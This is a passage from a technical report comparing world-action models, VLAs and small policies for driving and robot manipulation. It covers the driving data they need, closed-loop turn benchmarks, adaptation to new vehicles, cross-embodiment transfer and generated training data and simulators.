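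2. The video generator predicts the next four seconds at one frame a second. It takes three denoising steps and stops at a noise level of 0.6, so the picture is still very blurred.
3. The same network infers the car's path from that blurred future, the earlier frames and actions, and the car's speed, acceleration and curvature.
4. New camera images join the history, and the process repeats.

Shi and colleagues used a vision-language model to filter out simple scenes and selected up to 100,000 clips for training. They measured the error over four seconds, using either one fixed prompt for every scene or the step-by-step instructions.

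| Training clips | Hours | Error with a fixed prompt | Error with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 22 | 1.21 m | 1.01 m |
| 20,000 | 111 | 0.95 m | 0.94 m |
| 100,000 | 556 | 0.92 m | 0.83 m |

Training on 25 times as much driving data cut the error by 18% with instructions and 24% without. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the run with the least data repeated each clip about 600 times, and the run with the most data repeated each clip about 24 times.

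The most relevant test of the data claim compares the model with and without pretraining. Starting from random weights and using all 556 hours of driving data, the model had an error of 1.10 metres. The pretrained model had a lower error with only 22 hours of driving data. On these figures, pretraining cut the driving data needed to reach the same error by a factor of more than 25, one of the largest reductions measured in any of the driving or robot studies.

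The saving, though, is relative to training a network with 5 billion parameters from random weights. Nobody short of driving data would choose that approach, since a much smaller network would learn more easily from 556 hours. DriveWAM's pretraining may also include more than web video, because its base checkpoint may already contain LingBot-VA's 16,000 hours of robot training.

Pretrained weights alone were also not enough. When Shi and colleagues kept them but trained only on actions, the error rose to 1.23 metres, higher than when they started from random weights and trained with video prediction. Wu and colleagues had found something similar with the same generator on a robot benchmark.

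In tests on recorded drives, DriveWAM did slightly better than most VLAs. It scored 90.1 on NAVSIM with one front camera, compared with 89.1 for AutoVLA, which uses several cameras, and 88.4 for DriveVLA-W0. A version of DriveVLA-W0 that chooses among many preset paths scored 90.2. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) points out that several published driving VLAs change the action module, the inputs and the training stages at once, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence about their backbones.

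The gap was wider on 1,000 clips from NVIDIA's dataset, where DriveWAM's four-second error was 0.83 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's was 1.44. NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo on about 80,000 hours of driving, 144 times DriveWAM's 556. This does not establish a 144-fold reduction in the training data needed, because Shi and colleagues gave both models only the front camera, and Alpamayo normally uses four. DriveWAM had trained with that one camera, on clips from the same dataset, filtered to select difficult scenes. Shi and colleagues report no closed-loop test.

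### A small policy with 1,800 hours and no video prediction

In November 2026 KE:SAI, the non-profit laboratory that also works with Valeo, released a 68-million-parameter policy that beat both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. It was trained in under a day on one machine with eight H100 chips. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a policy without video pretraining needs a vast amount of driving data, as NVIDIA's 80,000 hours might suggest.

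KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public driving data, one forty-fourth of Alpamayo's total. About 1,650 hours came from NVIDIA's open dataset, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes. The policy receives the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier and the car's speed. Its training has three stages, and none of them predicts video:

1. The network learns to map the road from above and to locate objects, using labelled examples.
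2. It learns to drive from the camera images and the car's speed, with no route to follow.
3. It learns to use points on the intended route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead.

The order is meant to keep the policy from relying on the speed and route points instead of the cameras, as it could if they were available from the start. Even in the last stage, KE:SAI drops each route point 91% of the time, so three-quarters of the examples have no route points.

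If a small policy can outdo Alpamayo with so much less driving data and no world model, then DriveWAM beating Alpamayo with little driving data doesn't show that the world model made the difference. Pretraining could still reduce the driving data needed. KE:SAI didn't test the same policy with a video backbone, which might have needed fewer than 1,800 hours. The hour count also leaves out the labels used in the first stage, and the main selling point of video prediction is that it doesn't need them.

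The table puts the amounts side by side. A dash means that the system added nothing in that layer.

| System | General pretraining | Driving video without actions | Driving with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | – | Over 1,700 hours | About 100 hours |
| DriveVLA-W0, private dataset | Emu3 or Qwen2.5-VL | – | Up to 70 million frames |
| DriveWAM | Wan 2.2, through LingBot-VA's checkpoint | – | 22 to 556 hours |
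| Alpamayo 1 | Vision-language model | – | 80,000 hours |
| KE:SAI's policy | No video prediction | – | About 1,800 hours |

DriveVLA-W0's frames would equal about 9,700 hours of driving at two frames a second, but only 1,900 at ten. The Alpamayo figure of 80,000 hours counts only the data NVIDIA kept. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA likely selected it from more than a million hours.

Companies that put self-driving cars on the road still rely on large amounts of driving data. kashyap7x's *World Modeling for Physical AI* describes World Engine, a system that drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without anyone taking over. Its policy learned mainly by imitating human drivers, and a world model contributed only afterwards, by generating rare events for further training. kashyap7x thinks this approach still depends on millions of hours of recordings. Two hundred kilometres is also too short a distance to show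 how the car handles events that happen once in a hundred thousand kilometres.

### When the policies have to turn a corner

KE:SAI ran its own comparison with Alpamayo and co-hosts a competition in AlpaSim with NVIDIA, so an outside test is useful. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether released policies can complete 269 turns taken from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. A policy fails a turn if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, stalls, misses the turn or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count.

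Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built one of the policies, WA-JEPA, on Meta's world model V-JEPA 2. They first trained the model on nuPlan video, without action labels, to predict the features of future frames from past ones. They then trained it on NAVSIM's scenes to predict future features and the car's path together. WA-JEPA scores 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, where human drivers score 94.5.

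| Policy | Type | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | WAM | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| KE:SAI's policy | Neither | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

These results don't favour any one type. WA-JEPA was best in HUGSIM but nearly useless in AlpaSim. Alpamayo passed more AlpaSim turns than KE:SAI's policy, but with only 57 turns the difference could be chance. KE:SAI's policy did better than Alpamayo in the other two simulators and was the most consistent of the released policies, with a tiny fraction of Alpamayo's parameters.

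None of this was visible in NAVSIM scores. The four released policies with a score on NAVSIM's second version produced plans that succeeded on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's own turns, even under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a looser rule, the same policies passed 9% to 68% of turns. Traffic was rarely the reason for failure, since about nine in ten failed turns involved no collision with another vehicle.

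An overall closed-loop score can also hide it. WA-JEPA and KE:SAI's policy both score 0.46 in HUGSIM, but one passes 68% of the turns and the other 51%. Most HUGSIM scenarios add scripted vehicles, some of which steer straight for the car. The recorded human drive, which can't react, scores 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, so the overall score mostly measures how a policy copes with those vehicles.

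Gao and colleagues traced many of the failures to small errors in direction. They reran turns that a policy had passed, rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. KE:SAI's policy then failed 3 of 17 turns and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference. When they corrected the direction of the plans in failed turns, usually by less than 2 degrees, about half of those turns succeeded.

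Ordinary recordings contain few examples of such errors because human drivers correct them early. To supply examples, Gao and colleagues used DAgger, in which the policy drives in a simulator and a teacher labels what it should have done in each situation. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and retrained 5% of its parameters. Its pass rate in AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on driving logs, and to 76% after the closed-loop DAgger stage. The rate also rose from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM, neither of which was used in training.

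Without the examples from the policy's own driving, those final figures fell by 9 to 15 points. More hours of good human driving or more web video would hardly make up for this loss, because both mostly show cars that are already where they should be.

### New vehicles and new places

The clearest measurement of how a VLA adapts to a new vehicle comes from Das and colleagues, who adapted Alpamayo 1.5 from passenger cars to Class 8 trucks, the heaviest American category. The trailer cuts inside the cab's path, so a path that takes a car safely past roadworks could drag the trailer through the cones. The cameras also sit higher, and the truck responds more slowly.

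Before adaptation, Alpamayo's average error over 6.4 seconds was 2.64 metres on 26 recordings of a truck encountering roadworks and accidents. A simple calculation that used no camera and assumed the truck would keep its recent speed and rate of turn had a lower error, 2.04 metres. Das and colleagues then froze Alpamayo's 8.2-billion-parameter vision-language backbone and fine-tuned only its 2.3-billion-parameter action module on truck recordings.

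| Truck data | Error over 6.4 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.64 m |
| 229 scenes of roadworks and accidents | 1.17 m |
| 14,891 scenes of general truck driving | 1.29 m |

Training on the 229 scenes more than halved the error, which fell in all 26 test encounters. It also worked slightly better than training on 65 times as many general scenes, partly because the 229 scenes show the same kinds of events as the test. The comparison is still useful for deciding what to record. A small extra network that corrects the action module at each denoising step cut the remaining error by 14%, with no new data.

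So a VLA can also adapt to a new embodiment with a small amount of target data. As with DreamZero's move to the YAM robot, the model was first trained on a large amount of action-labelled data from similar machines. The result supports the claim that adaptation can take little data, but weakens the claim that this is unique to world models. A direct comparison would require adapting a driving WAM to the same truck with the same scenes, which nobody has done. The truck results also come only from recordings, and Das and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work.

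A policy can perform badly in an unfamiliar car if it hasn't been adapted. When Shi and colleagues ran VaVAM on NVIDIA's dataset, its error over three seconds was 2.31 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for DriveWAM, which had trained on that dataset. VaVAM is also older and smaller, so the unfamiliar cars and cameras explain only some of the difference.

There is less evidence about new cities and countries. None of these studies trains a policy in one country, adds a measured number of hours of driving data from another and reports how the driving changes. Gao and colleagues' results hint at how far performance can drop in unfamiliar scenes. The policies passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used for training or reported results on, and 36% in the other two. But the simulators differ in how they render streets and model the car's motion as well as in location,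 so the new locations may not explain the whole drop.

The competition that KE:SAI co-hosts could provide better evidence. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), one of the competition's tracks uses hidden scenes from nine countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The leaderboard gives each policy a capability score and a safety score. Scores for each country, along with the hours of driving data each team had from that country, would come much closer to showing what it takes to move a policy from one country's roads to another's.

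## Whether one base model serves both robots and cars

A driving policy that moves to another country still has to steer, brake and accelerate. A base model for both robots and cars has to serve bodies with hardly any controls in common. People who call such a base "shared" can mean three different things:

1. Separate adaptation: two teams start from the same pretrained weights, and each trains its own copy, one for an arm and one for a car.
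2. Joint training: one set of weights learns from robot actions and driving actions together before anyone specialises it.
3. Joint control: one finished model operates both the arm and the car, with no further training in between.

Several teams have already adapted the same base model separately for robots and cars. LingBot-VA is a robot model built from the Wan 2.2 video generator, and DriveWAM is a driving model built from a checkpoint by LingBot-VA's developers. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was adapted into a planner for Franka arms and, by another team, into the driving policy WA-JEPA. But neither case shows that the shared base improved anything. Shi and colleagues compared DriveWAM's starting weights with random ones but not with the original Wan 2.2, so their comparison doesn't show whether any robot training in the checkpoint helped driving, hurt it or made no difference.

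Joint training exists too, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is the main example. No one seems to have demonstrated joint control of an arm and a car. NaviBridge, the model in *What Transfers in Navigation?* (2026), comes closest. One checkpoint scored 40.74 on a hard version of the NAVSIM driving benchmark, just ahead of SparseWAM's 39.6 with the same single front view. The same checkpoint beat the OpenFly baseline by more than 20 percentage points at following flight instructions. NaviBridge ran a real four-legged robot and a real drone in closed loop, but on real roads it only predicted paths and didn't drive. All these machines have much the same job, which is to move a camera through space without hitting anything, and none of them has to pick anything up.

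A shared base model is worthwhile even if it only matches two separate ones, because it saves a very large pretraining run. But training on both robot and driving data could make the model worse at one of the two, so tests for harm matter as much as tests for improvement.

### One transformer, separate action layers

To train Cosmos 3 on hand work, driving, robots and moving cameras together, NVIDIA rewrote most actions as changes of pose, meaning position and orientation. If Tₜ is the pose of a camera or a hand at step t, the action is

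ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

which is the movement from the old pose to the new one, measured from the old one. Three numbers give the displacement and six give the rotation. A car needs only these nine numbers, for its front camera. A robot also needs nine for each hand and one for how far each gripper is open, and a person needs the positions of the fingertips.

Since these lists differ in length, each kind of body k has its own small layer, which turns its list x into a token z for the shared transformer:

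z = W⁽ᵏ⁾x + b⁽ᵏ⁾

A second layer turns the transformer's output back into an action. The weights W and b start from random values, and the car's layers never process a gripper movement. Cars and robot arms share only the transformer between the layers.

When NVIDIA built its policy for the Franka arm used in DROID, it replaced the arm's action layers and switched the actions from pose changes to joint positions. The policy therefore couldn't draw on knowledge of how to command a car. Any benefit from driving data had to come through the transformer, perhaps as a better representation of how movement changes an image.

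### What the rise from 28.1% to 36.8% measures

NVIDIA supports the use of Cosmos 3 as a base by citing a RoboLab comparison of two policies that differed only in their starting checkpoints. One checkpoint had only general pretraining, and the other had also been through mid-training, the stage that added actions. Each policy attempted each of RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks ten times with vague, default and specific instructions.

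| Policy | Vague | Default | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano with mid-training | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano without mid-training | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |

Both Cosmos policies have the same architecture, so it cannot explain the gap between them, although NVIDIA credits it. The result supports training on actions from several domains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those actions. Mid-training also included millions of selected clips of robots, driving and human activity, so the better checkpoint had trained on more relevant video as well. Its action data included recordings from DROID, the dataset both policies later trained on, so the better policy had already learned from the target robot.

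Driving supplied about 16% of the action hours, but the comparison can't show whether those hours helped. Testing that would require a third checkpoint with the same mid-training minus the driving data, and NVIDIA doesn't report one.

Without mid-training, Cosmos was level with π0.5, a good VLA, on the default instructions (bottom row of the table). Its lead on this benchmark appeared only after mid-training, though the two models also differ in size and in many other ways.

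NVIDIA also measured how quickly the two checkpoints learned the long tasks in LIBERO. After 1,000 training steps, the mid-trained checkpoint succeeded 91.4% of the time and the other 73.8%. After 2,000 steps, the rates were 97.4% and 95.2%. So mid-training saved computing time here, but the test didn't vary the number of demonstrations. NVIDIA presents the test as adaptation to an unseen embodiment, though LIBERO's simulated arm is a Franka, and mid-training had already included Franka arms.

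For driving, NVIDIA tested whether Cosmos 3 could work out a car's path from six-second videos. Mid-training lowered the smaller model's path error from 1.20 to 0.98 metres and the larger model's from 1.32 to 0.90. But the driving logs used in mid-training and the test videos both came from NVIDIA. Recovering the path a driver took is also much easier than choosing one, and the model never controlled a car in this test.

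### Adding driving data to robots, and robot data to cars

Another experiment in the same technical report comes much closer to testing transfer. NVIDIA trained one copy of the model on one kind of body for 2,000 steps, and another copy on an equal mix of that body and a second one for 4,000 steps, so that both copies had the same exposure to the first body. The table gives the lowest error in the model's generated actions across four attempts.

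| Scored on | Trained alone | Driving added | Camera motion added | Google Robot added | WidowX added | Two-armed Franka added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.083 | – | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Google Robot | 0.159 | 0.085 | 0.085 | – | 0.087 | 0.154 |
| WidowX | 0.213 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.103 | – | 0.190 |
| One-armed Franka | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.140 | 0.137 |
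| Two-armed Franka | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.071 | – |

Driving data roughly halved the error for three of the four robots and made almost no difference to the fourth. Data from the Google Robot or the WidowX cut the driving error by two-thirds. This is the best available evidence that data from cars can help robot arms and vice versa.

Some of the benefit may just come from longer training, since the shared transformer had twice as many steps in the mixed runs. The error in inferring a car's movement from video fell from 0.016 to between 0.006 and 0.008, whichever data source NVIDIA added. Even four hours of two-armed Franka manipulation data halved the error, and it's hard to see how that could help a model learn about steering. A useful control would use the extra 2,000 steps to train on video with no actions.

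Longer training can't be the whole explanation, though. With the same number of training steps, driving data helped the Google Robot a lot, while the small Franka dataset hardly helped. But camera-motion data helped exactly as much as driving data, and the WidowX data nearly as much. The model seems to have benefited from a large and varied supply of action-labelled video, more or less regardless of the body it came from. Camera motion is also easy to label, because software can estimate it from ordinary video. If it works as well as driving data, someone building a base model for robots has little need for a fleet of cars. The one-armed Franka is an odd exception, because only driving data halved its error.

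In the other direction, adding Google Robot or WidowX data made the model's predictions of driving video slightly worse, raising squared pixel error by roughly 4%. All these scores compare the model's output with recordings after short training runs, and an early lead can shrink quickly with more training, as it did in the LIBERO test.

NVIDIA also tested first-person video of people's hands, but only with a robot. When the model trained on this video first, the squared error in its predicted AgiBot video fell by roughly 20% to 30%. There seems to be no published test of whether such video improves a driving model.

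### Driving data on a real arm

*Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (Yang, Glossop and colleagues, 2024), which predates the current world models, tested a policy on a real arm with and without driving data in its training data. The policy had about 186 million parameters and was trained on data from arms, small mobile robots and cars. It learned to move towards a goal shown in a picture and did not predict video.

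They matched the different bodies by camera view. The arm's camera sat on its wrist and pointed down at the table, so driving forward corresponded to lowering the hand. Both movements make whatever is in the middle of the picture look bigger.

The arm attempted five tasks, such as picking the right object out of a cluttered group, 20 times each. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Training data | Success |
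|---|---|
| Arms only | 51% |
| Arms and small mobile robots | 64% |
| Arms, small mobile robots and cars | 71% |
| Arms, cars and a further dataset, M3ED, without the small mobile robots | 50% |

Each average comes from 100 attempts, so the seven-point gain from adding driving data could easily be chance. Without data from the small mobile robots, the driving data gave no benefit. Yang and colleagues report a 20% improvement from navigation and driving data together, but most of it seems to have come from the data on robots moving around buildings and along pavements.

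When the only added data came from TartanDrive, which an off-road vehicle recorded on trails, average success on four of the tasks fell to 11%, from 56% with arm data alone. Yang and colleagues suspect that indoor scenes help more because they have sharper angles and objects with clear edges. Motorways may be more like forest trails than kitchens in this respect, but the researchers didn't test motorways separately.

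They tested the opposite direction on wheeled robots, four-legged robots and a drone, but not on a car. Data from robot arms raised success by 5% to 7%, but they say this increase could be variation between runs.

### A case of harm

The Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team measured both directions in *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), which describes a vision-language model for cars and robots. The model mostly answers questions, such as where to grasp a pan or whether to give way, and doesn't control a robot. The table gives its average scores after different kinds of training.

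| Training | Robot questions | Driving questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on driving data alone made the model worse at robot questions. The largest drop was on affordances, meaning which parts of a scene a robot can grasp or use, from 38.7 to 26.3. Training on robot data alone did not improve its driving score. Mixing the two raised the robot score by 1.8 points over robot data alone but lowered the driving score by 2.2 points. The mixed run had about the same total training as the others, so it used less of each kind of data, which may explain the lower driving score.

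The staged version did best on both, and *MiMo-Embodied* concludes that the two fields "mutually reinforce one another". But the stages also included training on worked-out reasoning and a round of reinforcement learning, which the other versions didn't have. A driving-only model with the same extra stages might have scored just as well. The results show that one model can hold both kinds of knowledge if its developers train it carefully, which is enough for a shared base to be practical. They're weaker evidence that either field gains from the other, and little evidence about video pretraining, since the model started from images and text.

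### What can carry over

Some of what a model learns from dashcam video should also apply in a kitchen. Objects still exist when they're hidden, whether it's a cyclist behind a van or a mug behind a cereal box. When a camera moves forward, nearby cars or cups grow faster in the picture than distant ones. A ball rolling towards the edge of a table will probably keep rolling, as will one heading into the road. People also prepare for different actions in similar ways. A diner who looks at the salt and leans forward is about to reach for it, and a pedestrian who looks over a shoulder and leans off the kerb is about to cross.

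The experiments don't test these one by one, but they give some hints. When Yang and colleagues removed the goal picture, the benefit of mobile-robot data on their hardest grasping task shrank from 35 percentage points to 5. From that data, the arm seems to have learned how far away a goal is and in which direction, but not much about grasping.

*EgoStudy* (2026) found a similar limit in VLAs and WAMs trained on growing amounts of first-person human video. The models got better at predicting how a robot's wrist moves through space, but they didn't improve consistently on the wrist's rotation or the position of the fingertips. If fine finger movements don't transfer reliably from human video, they are unlikely to transfer from driving video, because a car is far less like a robot's hand than a human hand is.

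Other things differ so much that the target data has to teach them:

| Difference | Robot arm | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can move its hand straight sideways and close a gripper | Has to roll forwards or backwards to move sideways |
| Contact | Has to squeeze a peach hard enough to lift it | Should touch nothing but the road |
| Cameras | A wrist camera moves with the hand, and the object may fill its view | Cameras stay fixed to the body and look far down the road |
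| Speed | At 20 centimetres a second, a delay of a tenth of a second costs 2 centimetres | At 108 kilometres an hour, the same delay costs 3 metres |
| Acceptable error | Missing a cup's handle by 2 centimetres ruins the grasp, but the arm can usually try again | Being 2 centimetres off in a lane is harmless, but one crash in a thousand trips is far too many |

A shared base could therefore reduce the video each field needs without greatly reducing the need for the most expensive recordings. Robot developers would still need examples of contact, and car developers examples of near-collisions at speed.

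### What the companies say

Xiaomi, which makes cars and also works on robots, argues in KrASIA's *In conversation* that robot data could improve its cars for two reasons. Recordings of a humanoid grasping a cup can be precise to a centimetre or less. There is also plenty of robot data on what happens when things touch, whereas a driving system learns to avoid collisions without understanding what a collision is. The second reason is plausible, but Xiaomi's own figures don't yet support it, because robot data alone did not change the driving score.

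Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that in March 2026 Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, unveiled MindVLA-o1, a driving model that uses a compressed world model to simulate what might happen next. A second article from the agency says the company's foundation model will extend to robotics. Neither article gives a result for a robot.

Tesla and XPeng are developing humanoid robots alongside their cars, so they have reason to want one base model for both. KrASIA's *Xpeng's next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng* describes the two companies' technical plans as similar, but calls humanoids a long-term vision that is not yet commercial. A company can use the same chips, cameras and training software for both products without sharing any model weights, so developing both is little evidence that what a model learns for one transfers to the other.

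Developers can fine-tune NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 separately for a particular embodiment, camera layout, workspace or task. NVIDIA promises "one foundation, many robots", but its examples are all robot arms.

Li Auto's founder, Li Xiang, goes furthest in principle by regarding cars and robots as different forms of the same species, according to Gasgoo's *From Building Cars to 'Building Humans'*. The plan reported there puts the first phase of general humanoid robots between 2030 and 2035, so evidence from the company's own humanoids is probably years away.

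## World models as a source of training data and tests

A base model can also serve robots and cars without becoming part of their policies. It generates video that developers use as extra training data or as a simulated world for testing. The policy can be of any kind, including a VLA. If generated video replaces real demonstrations, world foundation models reduce the need for real data, but that reduction is not evidence of whether WAMs need less data than VLAs.

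### Generating robot demonstrations

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe how NVIDIA turned video generators into a source of robot demonstrations. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a video generator, usually Wan 2.1, on recordings of the robot, so that it learns how the robot looks and moves.
2. Photograph a starting scene, write an instruction such as to water the flowers, and generate videos of the robot doing it.
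3. Infer the actions with an inverse dynamics network trained on the same robot recordings.
4. Train a policy on the videos and inferred actions, either alone or mixed with real demonstrations.

UniPi also generates a video and infers actions from it, but does so when the robot needs a plan. DreamGen does this in advance, so a slow video generator doesn't delay the robot.

In the most ambitious test, NVIDIA trained the video generator and the inverse dynamics network on 2,884 recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking up and putting down objects in one laboratory. It then generated 50 videos for each of 14 new tasks, such as ironing a shirt, and trained its GR00T N1 VLA on those videos alone. Average success was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for the same VLA trained on the real pick-and-place recordings. In places where the robot had never worked, success rose from zero to 28.5%. The scores include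 partial credit and ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers on the 14 new tasks.

Nobody demonstrated the new tasks, so the knowledge of how to do them must have come from the video generator. That fits NVIDIA's argument that a robot can learn what should happen from web video and inverse dynamics from robot recordings. The target data was a set of photographs, but the 2,884 recordings in the action-labelled layer came from the same robot.

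Jang and colleagues also tested whether generated videos help with tasks that people have already demonstrated. They started with about 10 demonstrations of most tasks and added 40 to 300 generated ones. The last column gives the results for GR00T N1 trained on all the real demonstrations, 100 per task for the first two robots and 40 or 50 for the third.

| Robot | Few real demonstrations | Few real plus generated | All real demonstrations |
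|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 21% | 46% | 38% |

On the first two robots, generated videos gave 30% to 40% of the improvement that came from the extra real demonstrations. The SO-100 did better with generated videos than with all the real data, but that advantage comes entirely from one tic-tac-toe task and may be due to chance.

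A simulated kitchen benchmark, RoboCasa, shows how much less a generated demonstration is worth.

| Ordinary demonstrations | Success without generated data | Success with 240,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.6% |
| 720 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 2,400 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 7,200 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

Adding 240,000 generated demonstrations to the smallest set raised success by 6 points, while adding 1,680 ordinary ones raised it by 15. In every case, the video generator had also trained on 1,200 human demonstrations, so even the result in the first row depends on real examples. Jang and colleagues found that, as with DreamZero, most of the problems came from the generated videos, not the inferred actions.

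### Generating driving scenes

Driving companies have plenty of ordinary recordings, so they mainly want generated video of events that their cars rarely encounter. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates photorealistic 3D environments that respond to a user's actions. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the model on 6 February and uses the generated worlds to train its driving system on rare situations.

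The Waymo World Model generates camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Web video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce the output of its own sensors. In a generated scene, engineers can change how the Waymo car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead at a junction where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

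Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. But Waymo doesn't report how much of its own data it used to adapt Genie 3, how closely the generated scenes match real ones, or whether training on them made its cars safer. The announcement shows that a general video model can be useful to a company with nearly 200 million driverless miles, but it doesn't show that a company with little data could manage with one.

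Older simulators reconstruct recorded drives instead. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs that software can redraw from a new angle. The result is accurate near the recorded path but becomes inaccurate further away, where the view includes areas the cameras never recorded, such as the space behind a parked van. According to kashyap7x, these reconstructions typically extend only a few metres around the car, which keeps the simulated drives short.

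*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a driving simulator that generates video with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. NVIDIA made OmniDreams by training Cosmos-Predict2.5 on about 21,000 hours of driving. The two simulators' video was about equally realistic when the car stayed near the recorded path. As the car moved away from it, NuRec's quality fell sharply and OmniDreams's fell much less. However, the comparison measures realism, and a realistic video can still be inaccurate. For example, a generator can add a convincing bicycle behind a van when the real scene had none.

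Developers also combine the two methods. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a generator that uses a reconstruction of the street to keep buildings and lane markings in place. The model also generates video of robot arms from their planned movements, which makes it one of the few generators that serve both robotics and self-driving.

kashyap7x explains that in the simulators from NVIDIA, Waymo and the British company Wayve, a separate traffic generator plans where the other road users go, and the video model turns that plan into pictures. The behavior of simulated road users therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what the video model has learned about people. Whether a pedestrian steps into the road, for example, depends largely on the traffic generator, though the video model may determine how the pedestrian's legs move.

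### Comparing generated and real scores

A generated world is useful for testing if policies that do well in it also do well in reality. Researchers usually measure this with the Pearson correlation, r, between the policies' generated and real success rates, which is 1 when plotting one rate against the other gives a rising straight line. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on a real robot, and 10%, 20% and 30% in a generated world, r is 1 even though every generated score is half the real one. A high correlation therefore helps a developer choose between policies, but doesn't show whether the best one is reliable enough to use.

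A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), checks the order:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. The term vᵢⱼ is 1 if the generated world ranks policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains that the measure gives more weight to a mistake when the two policies' real success rates are far apart.

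*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares simulated tests with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings and used it to test eight versions of a VLA on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. When the researchers changed the background or added unfamiliar objects, the best version's simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.86. The team also used the simulator to find dangerous behaviour, such as a gripper touching a person's hand while reaching for a block, and then reproduced it with props. Each simulated test lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

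*PlayWorld* (2026), which trained its world model on a robot's unsupervised play, reports a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, with 90 real sessions each. That world model received each policy's actions as a fixed sequence, so the policy never had to react to the generated video. The actions probably came from the real sessions. If so, they already reflected what had happened there, which would make the outcome easier to predict.

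For cars, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compares six versions of a driving policy in its generated world and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one score counts good driving and the other counts incidents. With only six versions, the standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

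*NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that four driving policies ranked in the same order in two simulators, OmniDreams and NuRec, over 501 scenes. Three of the policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. The test counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best, and it compared the simulators with each other, not with real driving.

Scores from world models can be too high or too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two world models made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, in a small test with five real attempts per task and policy. The number of denoising steps can also change how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that when some world models were run with only two denoising steps to save time, they ranked the VLA Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real result.

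### The circularity problem

A generator can't reliably reproduce physics or behaviour it hasn't learned. If its video shows a gripper lifting a wet glass that would slip in reality, a policy trained on that video learns a bad grasp and then passes a test in the same generated world. The problem is worst for rare events, which developers most want to generate but have few recordings to check against.

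*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its generator closely reproduced the movements of a robot's arm but was less accurate about what happened to the objects. Generated grasps also tend to succeed too often. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed.

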